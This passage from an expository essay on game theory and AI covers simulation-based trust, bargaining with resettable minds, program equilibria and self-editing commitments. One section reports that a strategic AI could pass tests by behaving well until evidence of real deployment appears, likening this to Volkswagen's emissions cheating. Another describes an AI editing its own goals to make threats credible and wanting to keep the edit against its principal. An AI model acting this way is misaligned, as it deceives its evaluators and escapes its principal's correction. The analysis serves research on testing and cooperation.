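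An unpredictable coin also helps the simulated player in the Commitment Game, if Bob always simulates Ann and responds to the probabilities he sees. If Ann plays Left a third of the time and Right otherwise, Up and Down both give Bob an expected payoff of 2/3. If he breaks the tie in her favour, he plays Up. Ann then expects 7/3, compared with 2 when Bob could predict her exact move, while his payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

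Alice can protect herself if she has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money somewhere that is safer but taxed more. The table lists her payoff first.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

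If the robot cooperates less than about 88.2% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust. The robot earns its owner much less under partial trust, so he has a reason not to lower the cooperation rate below 88.2%. At that rate, Alice expects a gain of about 5.9 before paying for simulation.

In one equilibrium, the owner then usually sends the 88.2% robot but 8% of the time sends one that always defects. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time, trusting it fully if it is the 88.2% robot and walking out if it is the defector. The rest of the time, she trusts the robot partially without simulating it. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and the owner's is about 17.2. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

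Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help in this way whenever some form of partial trust has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust, as long as the owner gains enough from full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. The robot must also be unable to tell how much Alice trusts it. They prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, learning the probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both. If the robot could see Alice's choice, it could always defect when she trusted it only partly, so partial trust would be useless to her as an alternative.

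Simulation can also help if the players have to coordinate before trust becomes an issue. Suppose Alice and the owner prefer different joint projects. They will fail if they choose different ones, and even if they choose the same one, she may not trust the robot, so without simulation neither takes part. If simulating the robot takes few resources, there can be an equilibrium in which the owner usually sends a robot for Alice's favourite project but occasionally sends one for his own, which gives her a reason to simulate the robot.

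Unpredictability also solves the password problem. If Ann uses a random generator that Bob can't copy, simulating her shows him only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this to build a game in which easy simulation helps both players if it reveals only the probabilities of each move, but not if it reveals the exact move.

### Telling the simulation from reality

Simulation can build trust only if the simulated player can't tell when it is being simulated. If Bobble's AI remembered being tested, it would know the next run was real and it could safely defect. Alice would expect this and walk out, so Bobble may want its AI to forget the test. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) contains a game in which giving Bobble a perfect memory likewise makes both players worse off.

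Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, warn that a strategic AI could do something similar. It may not need to recognize the test. If it expects clear evidence when a situation is real, it can behave well whenever that evidence is missing and defect when the evidence appears. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) extends the model to simulators that test an agent several times and in more than one scenario before deciding whether to deploy it.

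The simulator also needs to know that the copy matches the opponent it will face. Bobble could give Alice fake source code, or change the AI after she has tested it. In the Commitment Game, Ann could let Bob copy her while she intends to play Right, and then change her mind. He would see the copy play Right and reply with Up, but she would play Left, so she would get 3 and he would get nothing. If he suspects this, he will ignore the copy and play Down. Ann therefore gets the benefit of the first move only if she can convince him that she hasn't changed since he copied her.

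## Bargaining with a mind that can be reset

If Bob can reset Ann after each offer, he can see how she responds to different offers, and she will remember none of them. Running a fresh copy of her for each offer would give him the same information.

### A sale with rehearsals

Suppose Ann is selling something that Bob values at 100. The lowest price she would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only she knows it. Bob makes one offer, which she can take or leave. If he offers *b*, she accepts with probability *b*/100. He gains 100 − *b* if she accepts, so his expected gain is *b*(100 − *b*)/100. This is largest at *b* = 50, where it is 25. Ann accepts that offer half the time and gets an average of 25 above her lowest price when she does, so her expected gain is 12.5.

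If Bob can rehearse as often as he likes, he raises his offer a little at a time, resetting Ann after each refusal, until she says yes. He then pays exactly her lowest price. That price averages 50, so he expects to gain 50, and Ann gains nothing.

Ann is worse off, but she and Bob together now gain 50 instead of 37.5. With a single offer, half of the possible sales don't happen, even though Bob always values the good at least as much as Ann does. With unlimited rehearsal, all of the sales happen, but Bob gets the whole gain.

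Bob needs few trials. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range that might contain Ann's lowest price, so *k* trials can narrow it to 100/2^*k*, and seven can bring it below 1. If he has only a few trials, he does better to test somewhat below the middle of the range. With one trial, he should test 33⅓. If Ann agrees, he pays that, and if she refuses, he resets her and offers 66⅔. The table shows what Bob and Ann can each expect when Bob uses his trials as well as possible.

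| Trials before the real offer | Bob's expected gain | Ann's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 7 | 49.6 | 0.4 | 50.0 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0 | 50 |

### What memory protects

Ann loses because she answers each offer as though it were the only one. A seller who remembered turning down 30 and then 40 would notice that the offers were rising and hold out for more.

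*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies the same problem with the roles reversed. A seller of advertising space deals repeatedly with one buyer and tries to learn what she will pay. If she accepts every price up to what the space is worth to her, the seller ends up charging her nearly that much. But if she turns down prices she would be glad to pay, a seller who relies on a standard learning algorithm will conclude that she won't pay much and lower the price.

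How well this works depends on her patience. If each round matters to her only 90% as much as the one before, all the rounds together are worth no more than ten times the first, so she would lose more than she gains by turning down good deals for long. Amin and colleagues give pricing algorithms that shrink the seller's average loss per round towards zero against such a buyer. They also prove that if she is perfectly patient, the seller's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the algorithm.

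A buyer who appears only once has no reason to hide what she would pay, because the seller can use that information only on other people. A mind that forgets each offer behaves like this one-time buyer, but the other side can use what it learns against that same mind.

### A rule that gives nothing away

Ann can't remember the rehearsals, but she can decide beforehand how to answer offers. Suppose she resolves never to sell below 75, even if her lowest price is 10. Bob can rehearse a thousand times and will learn only that she says no to 74 and yes to 75. If her lowest price is above 75, she holds out for that instead, and he can still discover it. Overall, Ann expects to gain 28.1 and Bob 21.9. As in the Commitment Game, Bob's ability to see her answer in advance lets her move first.

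If Ann were certain that Bob values the good at 100, she could set the floor at 99. She usually won't know how much he values it, so a high floor loses some sales. If she would sell for 20 and Bob would pay 60, a floor of 75 prevents a deal worth a combined 40 to them.

Suppose Bob's value is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without the rule, unlimited rehearsal leads to a sale whenever Bob values the good more than Ann does, which is half the time, and his expected gain is 16.7. With the rule, they trade only about 22% of the time. Ann's expected gain rises from 0 to 7.0, but Bob's falls to 2.6, so their combined gain drops from 16.7 to 9.6.

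The rule also protects Ann only if she follows it when Bob offers 50 and says this is his final offer. If her lowest price is 20, refusing a genuine final offer costs her 30. Schelling's bargainers had to convince the other side that they were bound, but Bob can find out by testing Ann. He will believe she follows the rule if she really does, even if she never announces it, and he will soon discover a bluff.

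Bob can also search for an excuse that will persuade her to accept a low offer. If any given excuse has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred will work, and a 95% chance with three hundred. He can then reset her and use the successful excuse in the real sale. A seller who almost never makes exceptions would therefore do badly against Bob, even though she would do well against ordinary customers.

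Knowing that Bob rehearses may help Ann keep her rule. Suppose her lowest price is 20, he offers 50, and he would raise the offer to 75 if she refused in a rehearsal. Refusing costs her 30 if the offer is real, but if it is a rehearsal, refusing gains her 25 in the later sale. She should refuse if she thinks the chance of a rehearsal is above 6/11, or about 55%. An updateless agent can keep the rule without this calculation. Other agents may need a contract that penalizes them for selling too low, or a change to their own goals.

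### When a conversation can be rolled back

*The Artificial Self* (2026), an essay about how AI systems understand themselves, describes a similar weakness in chatbots. Many chat services let users return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently. A person who distrusts the other side in a negotiation can refuse, voice the suspicion or play along to learn more. If an AI voices its suspicion, the user can go back to an earlier point and use what it said against it, and the AI won't remember the exchange.

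The essay argues that the mere possibility of repeated resets substantially weakens an AI's bargaining position. It recommends that the AI disclose less in each exchange and rely more on fixed policies than on justifying each decision separately.

In Ann's sale, her fixed policy protects her more than saying less does, because it works however many trials Bob runs. If she refuses 50 and explains that she can't go below 62, he needs no more trials. He learns less from a refusal without an explanation, but seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find her price to within 1. Saying less therefore helps her if each trial takes him time or money.

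The sale also suggests that the essay's claim is too broad. If Bob already knows Ann's rule and believes she will follow it, she expects 28.1 whether or not he can rehearse. Resets mainly hurt a bargainer who judges each offer on its merits.

*The Artificial Self* describes other difficulties an AI has with deals. It may not know how far to trust what it is told, it has little recourse if the other side misleads it, and nobody has a clear way to hold it to its own promises. It could negotiate less cautiously if it had strong evidence that nobody would roll back the conversation. The essay treats whether to allow rollbacks as a design choice, and notes that companies using AI for customer service are unlikely to let customers rewind the conversation.

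These conclusions about bargaining rest on argument, and the experiments described alongside them are about identity. *Models differ in identity propensities* reports one in which researchers gave 15 language models a description of what they were and asked them to rate possible replacements for it from −2 to +2. Coherent descriptions that identified a model with its trained parameters or its character averaged nearly +0.6, while a self-contradictory one averaged −1.72. In a second experiment, models given one of six coherent identities chose to keep it between 75% and 96% of the time on average.

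This may matter for resets, because an AI that identifies only with the current conversation has less reason to keep a rule for the sake of the next one. But neither experiment had the models bargain with someone who could reset them, so neither tests whether resets lead models to accept worse deals or whether fixed policies would prevent that.

### When forgetting pays

Someone may gain by choosing to forget. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that makes a player forget selected information but remember taking the pill. Other players can see the player take it.

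In an example credited to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper serves the same customer on two days. The most he would pay is the same on both days, and is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1. If the shopkeeper remembers him, then in one equilibrium she charges 30 cents on the first day. If he buys, she charges 60 cents on the second day, and if he doesn't, she charges 30 cents again. He therefore buys on the first day only if he would pay at least 60 cents. A customer willing to pay 50 cents turns down the 30-cent price on the first day to avoid revealing too much about what he would pay.

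The shopkeeper earns 45 cents on average over the two days. If she takes the pill and forgets him overnight, she charges 50 cents each day, sells half the time, and earns an average of 50 cents in total. The customer no longer has to hide what he would pay, but his expected gain falls from 32.5 cents to 25.

*The Curse of Knowledge* similarly finds that a monopolist who can recognize customers from their past purchases would earn more by committing to a uniform price, and so is better off not collecting the information. Remembering hurts these sellers because their customers can anticipate how they will use what they learn, but it helps Bob because Ann doesn't anticipate anything if she has no rule.

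Forgetting can also protect a bargainer from an opponent's reputation for toughness. Schlegel and Sun describe a carpet seller who asks $10,000 for a rug and a buyer who offers $4,000. Each thinks the other may be too stubborn to move, so each pretends to be stubborn, and they waste time until one gives in. If the buyer visibly takes a pill that makes him lose track of how long he has been waiting, there is an equilibrium in which the seller accepts $4,000. But they don't show that this is the only equilibrium. Losing track of time makes the buyer behave the same way at every moment, and he could also do that by always being ready to pay $10,000.

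In another example, a gang extorts money from local businesses and kills anyone who offers too little, so that later victims will pay more. If only one owner takes the pill to forget the murders, he gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners take it together in front of the gang, there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the gang accepts.

Schlegel and Sun formally define how the pill changes what a player can distinguish, then work out equilibria for particular games. They don't prove a general theorem about when forgetting helps. They claim in the introduction that games with the pill "strictly dominate" solutions that assume perfect memory, which is more than their examples establish. They only sketch how it could be used to avoid wars, shield juries from inadmissible evidence and verify dating profiles.

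### Making forgetting verifiable

For software, Schlegel and Sun propose replacing the pill with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer meant to stop even its owner from reading or altering what runs inside. Outsiders can use cryptography to check which program is running there. Schlegel and Sun cite tests on one generation of Nvidia chips in which this protection reduced performance by no more than 7%.

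The same hardware could support one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets. If Ann ran as a one-time program, Bob could make her only one offer. Without a rule, she would again expect to gain 12.5 instead of nothing, but half the sales would fail, so the total gain would fall from 50 to 37.5.

Verifiable forgetting could also make new trades possible. Someone selling information has to let the buyer inspect it, but after seeing it the buyer no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer pay through an intermediary before inspecting the information. If he doesn't want it, he gets his money back after taking a pill that makes him forget it.

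In *Bits Of Secrets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson described how copying minds could let one person use a secret to persuade another without revealing it. Suppose Ann wants to persuade Bob not to go to a party without telling him that his former partner will be there. They put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where Ann's copy tells Bob's copy the reason. The box then outputs a single yes or no from Bob's copy and erases both copies.

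Even negotiating through copies in a box can leak information. Bob learns something from Ann's suggestion to use the box, and the length of the conversation could carry a hidden message, so Hanson recommends running every box for a standard time. Ann's copy could also threaten Bob's copy by saying that Ann has committed herself to hurting Bob unless his copy gives the answer she wants. To counter this, Hanson proposes including an independent judge in the box who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void.

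The number of runs also needs a limit. If Bob could use such a box to ask whether Ann would accept a given price, and her copy answered honestly, seven runs would again reveal her lowest price to within 1.

The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted secrets from sealed environments by measuring how long memory operations take and by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions come next. Sealing Ann inside one also doesn't stop rehearsals if Bob can save the state of the whole environment and restart it, so the hardware needs a record of past runs that he can't wind back. A proof that one instance of Ann ran only once also doesn't cover any copy that Bob made before she went in.

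## When both sides simulate each other

In the trust game, only Alice can run a copy of the other player, Bobble's AI. If both sides can run copies of each other, each has to predict a player who may also be predicting it. Game theorists study this with program games, in which people submit computer programs to play for them. Each program receives the others' source code before it chooses a move.

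Suppose Ann and Bob can each take 1 for themselves or give 3 to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which giving is cooperating and taking is defecting. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players choose their moves directly, both defect and get 1. If each instead submits a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 3. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, leaving them with at most 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites work on such games by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988). In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs where no player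 can gain by changing only their own.

When two copies of Ann were selling the same combination to Bob, a copy who followed causal decision theory undercut her twin because her choice had no effect on the twin's. Here Ann submits the cooperative program even if she follows causal decision theory, because Bob's program reads hers and responds to it.

This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob's code contains one extra space, the two programs no longer match and both defect. They also defect if he writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which means the same as Ann's version. Ann and Bob can agree on a text beforehand, but two people who write their programs separately will almost never produce the same one.

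### Running the other program

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its move. This works if only one side does it, but if both do, Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on, and neither ever chooses a move.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple remedy, a program that cooperates with some small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates how the opponent would play against it and makes the same move.

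Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each time it runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.05. Here is one way Ann's move might come about.

| Level | Program | Number drawn | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann's, for real | 0.62 | Runs Bob's program |
| 2 | Bob's, simulated | 0.31 | Runs Ann's program |
| 3 | Ann's, simulated | 0.88 | Runs Bob's program |
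| 4 | Bob's, simulated | 0.03 | Cooperates outright |

The program at level 3 copies the move from level 4, level 2 copies level 3, and Ann's real program cooperates. Bob's real program runs a separate chain of simulations, which may differ in length but also ends in cooperation.

Let *L* be the expected number of levels in a chain. There is always one level, and with probability 0.95 it starts a new chain with the same expected length. So *L* = 1 + 0.95*L*, which gives *L* = 1/0.05 = 20. On average, then, a chain consists of the real program and 19 simulations. About 0.6% of chains go beyond 100 levels.

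Could Bob do better with a less cooperative program? If his program cooperates with probability *x*, Ann's cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*x*. Bob's expected payoff is then

(1 − *x*) + 3(0.05 + 0.95*x*) = 1.15 + 1.85*x*.

This is largest when *x* is 1, so he does best by always cooperating. If his program always defects, he gets 1.15 and Ann gets 0.95, slightly less than the 1 she would get by always defecting too. A smaller ε would reduce her loss but make the chains longer. They average 100 levels at ε = 0.01.

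Bob's program can't cheat by behaving well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, because it receives the same input whether Ann's program is simulating it or it is choosing Bob's real move. Extra spaces in Bob's code don't matter, because Ann's program responds only to what Bob's program does.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Ann and Bob play only once, but the outright cooperation at the bottom of the chain takes the place of the first round.

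One drawback is that the program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that it isn't obvious how bad this is. Bob might choose at random from a series of programs. The bottom one always cooperates, and each of the others cooperates only if Ann's program cooperates with the one below it. When Ann's program meets the bottom one, it may be in a simulation run by the next program up, so defecting could be a mistake.

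### Proof instead of simulation

Programs can also avoid the endless loop by proving how each other will behave. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program that searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When this program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. Defection seems inevitable, since each copy could cooperate only after proving that the other had found a proof. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both copies would defect.

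The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", then it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the claim would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both cooperate, by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

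The same reasoning can lead to a bad result. Critch and colleagues show that if two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect, both will defect, even though such programs look more generous.

Unlike Oesterheld's program, a program that requires proof never cooperates with a defector. But checking every possible proof takes far too long, so a practical version would have to try promising proofs first. It may also be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas running one is easy. Ann and Bob can use different methods, because Oesterheld's program and one that relies on proof will cooperate with each other.

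Another approach is to have AI systems write their strategies as readable code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly revise one player's code in response to the other's. They report that this worked in several coordination games and in a game where players gather food together on a grid. The players in these games mostly want the same thing, so we can't learn much from the results about how well the method would work when players threaten each other.

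### What simulation can enforce

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare code can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs the players can achieve by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. Game theorists call a result like this a folk theorem.

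Oesterheld's method can't sustain all of these outcomes, even with two players. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player has $3, which doubles if he sends it to the other. She can then return $2 or $4. Suppose the players want an equilibrium in which he sends the money and she returns each amount at random about half the time. A program that receives only one simulated move can't determine whether she is keeping to those odds or returning $2 too often.

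A third player causes a worse problem, because the number of simulations tends to grow each round. Suppose Carol joins, and each program simulates both of the others unless it cooperates outright. With ε = 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average. These start 3.61 more, and the twentieth round has about 376,000.

About 95% of these runs never end. Let *f* be the probability that a program eventually stops. It stops if it cooperates outright or if both of the simulations it starts stop, so *f* = 0.05 + 0.95*f*². The solutions are 1 and 1/19. The probability of stopping within a given number of levels starts at 5% and never rises above 1/19, so *f* is 1/19.

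The programs could each simulate one randomly chosen opponent instead. This works if defecting punishes everyone equally, as in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. But suppose Ann can punish Bob only by taking 3 from him and giving it to Carol, and can punish Carol only by taking 3 from her and giving it to Bob. If Carol's program defects in the simulation, it may be defecting unprovoked, or it may be punishing Bob for doing so. Ann's program can't determine which of them to punish.

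Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program choose its depth before it simulates the others. A program at depth 3 runs all the programs at depths 0, 1 and 2 by controlling the random numbers they receive. A program at depth 0 acts at once, so the process always ends. Each program also sees a whole history of moves, which shows who defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores their results can finish in a reasonable time.

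If the programs can all read the same random numbers, they will all be at the same depth, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value. If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these payoffs cannot be reached in equilibrium.

Their example has three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off while the others cooperate gets 14, and they get nothing. The others can stop him only if both hire lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Without shared random numbers, the two honest pirates' programs are often at different simulation depths, so one may detect the betrayal while the other misses it. Against the programs Cooper and colleagues propose, a pirate who defects three quarters of the time can expect at least 10.66 pieces. They also prove that no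 other program that relies on simulation can sustain full cooperation here, provided it doesn't do things like looping forever to harm the other players.

### Watching a simulation together

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, avoid these difficulties by having the players share one simulation. Before Ann and Bob act, a machine shows them a simulation of themselves playing the same game. With only a single simulation, they still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because once they see it, they know that they are the real players and that nobody is watching them.

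The simulated Ann and Bob therefore need a machine too, which shows them another simulation, and so on. So that this doesn't go on forever, each machine has a small chance, such as 1%, of not running a simulation. The players whose machine doesn't run one must act at once. Everyone above them sees all the moves made below, but can't tell whether anyone above them is watching.

Suppose each player cooperates unless someone has defected in the simulations below. Ann has seen only cooperation and is thinking of defecting. Let *p* be the probability that a machine runs a simulation. She is real with probability 1 − *p*, in which case defecting gets her 4. With probability *p*, she is in a simulation, and the players above her will see her defect and all defect too, so the real Ann gets 1. Her expected payoff from defecting is 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. Cooperating gets her 3, so she cooperates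 if *p* is at least 1/3.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly. The probability that exactly *k* simulated rounds come before the real one is *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). In a repeated game where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before, the round after the first *k* has this same weight in the average payoff. Any set of strategies therefore earns the same on average in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games also holds here, for any number of players.

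The equivalence assumes that the players cannot tell a simulation from reality and that they care only about the real game. This makes the method different from the threat against Dr. Evil, which relies on his fear of being tortured as a copy. Here nobody harms the simulated Ann, who cooperates because her move will influence the real Bob.

The number of simulations must also have no known limit. Suppose the machines never run more than three. Players who see three know that they are real, so they defect. Players who see two foresee this and have no reason to cooperate either, and the same is true of players who see fewer. Cooperation breaks down in the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, although some other games allow cooperation even with a fixed number of rounds.

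The players don't need to settle the dispute between self-sampling and self-indication. Only one pair in any run has seen exactly *k* simulations, so self-indication and the narrow form of self-sampling give the same probabilities.

Kovarik and colleagues think the method would already work in simple cases. For example, Alice and Bob could each authorize Cecile, whom they both trust, to give up to $100,000 of their money to a charity. Each would send her a program that receives a list of simulated donations and outputs a number. The programs have no other contact with the world, so nothing available to them distinguishes the real run from a simulated one. If the programs had to send the money from online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks.

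### Unequal deals backed by punishment

Folk theorems cover unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Bob submits a matching program that always cooperates, and defects against everything else. Ann then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, and Bob gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. He would like her to cooperate more, but any other program would get him at most 1.

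She could demand even more. The table shows what each of them gets if Bob always cooperates.

| Ann cooperates | Ann gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 60% of the time | 3.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 40% of the time | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 1/3 of the time | 3.67 | 1 | 4.67 |

Below 1/3, Bob does better by defecting, so Ann can't push him any further. Joint simulation allows the same kind of extortion. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one player must cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by 10. If each machine has a 1% chance of refusing, the victim's expected payoff is about 2.69 and the extortionist's is about 3.10.

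Transparent programs can also enforce threats that would leave the victim worse off than having no dealings with the threatener. In the earlier example, Bob demands 30 from Ann and threatens to spend 10 to make her lose 40 if she refuses. The threat was empty when he could only simulate her and make his best reply, but a program can commit him to carrying it out. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

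| | Bob's program punishes refusal | Bob's program never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's program pays | −30, 30 | −30, 30 |
| Ann's program refuses | −40, −10 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria. In one, Bob's program punishes refusal and Ann's program pays. In the other, Ann's program refuses no matter what Bob does, and he submits a harmless program because punishing her would cost him 10.

If Ann writes a program that reads Bob's code and pays only if his program would punish her, he has a reason to submit the threatening program, since it gets him 30 and the harmless one gets him nothing. By adapting to his code, she has let him commit first. She does better with a program that ignores his threat, provided he knows about her program before he writes his own. Oesterheld told Filan that a state's rule against negotiating with terrorists is a bit like a line in its source code.

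### Which equilibrium would they reach?

The folk theorems don't predict which of these equilibria the players will reach. Kovarik and colleagues expect the worst ones to be rare, because people have to agree to let a program play for them, and they will do so only if they expect to gain. This would protect Ann from a bad deal if refusing to take part returned her to an ordinary game in which Bob leaves her alone. It wouldn't help if his program also punished people who refused. Even voluntary participation doesn't rule out the 60% deal, since Bob gets 1.8 from it and only 1 without it.

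If the players can talk first, whoever proposes the programs has an advantage. Ann can show Bob her code, say that she has already submitted it, and leave him to choose between 1.8 and at most 1. But Bob may have done the same thing a minute earlier, like Schelling's two final offers crossing in the mail. If each has submitted a program that cooperates 60% of the time when the other always cooperates, and otherwise defects, both programs defect and both players get 1.

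Custom could also settle the matter. If most people submit Oesterheld's program, a greedy program gains little. Oesterheld's program would cooperate only 62% of the time against one that cooperates 60% of the time whatever its opponent does. The owner of the 60% program would get 2.26, compared with 3 for cooperating fully.

Players could also reduce the damage from a clash by punishing less. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could stay fairly cooperative towards an opponent that takes too much, punishing it just enough that it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose Ann's program cooperates 60% of the time and Bob's responds by cooperating 86% of the time. Ann gets 0.4 + 2.58 = 2.98, slightly less than the 3 she would get from an equal deal. Bob gets 0.14 + 1.8 = 1.94, much more than the 1 he would get if both defected. But this works only if Ann's program accepts 86%. If it defects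 in response to anything less than full cooperation, they both end up with 1.

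## Rewriting a mind to bind it

A program that plays one game for its owner commits the owner only in that game. If Ann is herself software, she can edit her own goals, and the edit will affect everything she does afterwards. Her principal, the person or organization she acts for, could also make the edit.

Editing a mind can change what it will later want. Schelling's bargainers couldn't do this, so they relied on bets, contracts and discarded steering wheels. Suppose again that Bob demands 30 from Ann and threatens to spend 10 to make her lose 40 if she refuses. If he first edits himself to enjoy punishing a refusal as much as gaining 11, he will want to carry out the threat, so it becomes credible. Ann can defend herself in the same way. If she edits herself to hate yielding to threats as much as losing 11, paying Bob the 30 becomes as bad for her as losing 41, so she would rather refuse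 and lose 40.

Pride and anger work a bit like this in people, but people can't turn them on whenever they would be useful. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of Inigo Montoya, a character in *The Princess Bride* who devotes his life to revenge because his father was murdered. An AI would only have to alter its code to become that committed.

An edit of this kind also tends to give the edited mind a reason to keep it. Once Ann hates yielding, she doesn't want to remove the hatred, because without it she would yield. But her principal could still reverse the edit, and Bob might pay him to do it.

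### How the other side can check

Bob has to know about Ann's edit before he commits, or it won't deter him. If he can read her code, he may find the change, but nobody can simply read off the goals of a large neural network. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann (2017) suggests that one side could instead run a faithful simulation of the other and watch how it responds. As in the Commitment Game, this works only if the copy matches the agent that will make the decision.

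Past behaviour is weaker evidence. If Ann has never received a serious threat, nothing she has done shows how she would respond to one. A developer could make an AI's goals easier to check by building them in from the start and letting outsiders watch the process.

Checking what another AI has done takes time, even if the check is perfect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. If verification is delayed, both may bind their successors before either learns what the other has done.

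### Racing to commit

Suppose Ann and Bob can each edit themselves once, without knowing whether the other has already done so. If Ann doesn't edit herself, Bob will find out that she is open to threats, edit himself to commit to one, and take 30 from her. If she edits herself to refuse, she loses nothing if he hasn't committed, because he will see that threatening her is pointless. If he has already committed, she loses 40. So she should edit herself if she thinks the chance that he has already committed is below 3/4.

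Bob gains 30 if he commits first and loses 10 if Ann has already committed, so his threshold is also 3/4. If each thinks there is a one-half chance that the other has already committed, both edit themselves. Ann then loses 40 and Bob loses 10, the result both most wanted to avoid. Waiting doesn't help either of them, because the other is more likely to have committed by then.

Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019, focusing on agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He called them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to anyone who has credibly committed to a threat. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

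Which agent commits "first" here depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on the date. An agent that commits in 2050 without having thought about its opponent can still be first, even if the opponent committed in 2040 after working out what the agent would do. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they learn much about each other, and so before they know enough to commit well. Adopting an updateless decision theory doesn't avoid this problem because, as Kokotajlo points out, it is like making a great many commitments at once.

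In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then edit themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than Nash's solution would give as bullying. The other uses a rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could get. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

These rules can differ even in a simple case. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100, but Bob has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule still gives them 50 each. The most Ann could get is 100 and the most Bob could get is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the 100 in that same ratio, giving her 66⅔ and him 33⅓. If Ann has committed to that rule and Bob to Nash's, each asks only for what they think is fair, but their demands add up to 116⅔.

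Even very intelligent agents may fail to avoid this. Kokotajlo argued that an agent may have to commit while it is still young and less wise than it will become. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents may make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts in their reasoning.

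Yudkowsky thought that only agents who act rather like idiots would get caught in such races. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and get nothing if they can't agree. If someone demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than $5, so demanding more gains him nothing, however early he committed to it. In the example with the two rules, Bob would accept Ann's demand for 66⅔ almost three quarters of the time, so they would fight about one time in four instead of every time.

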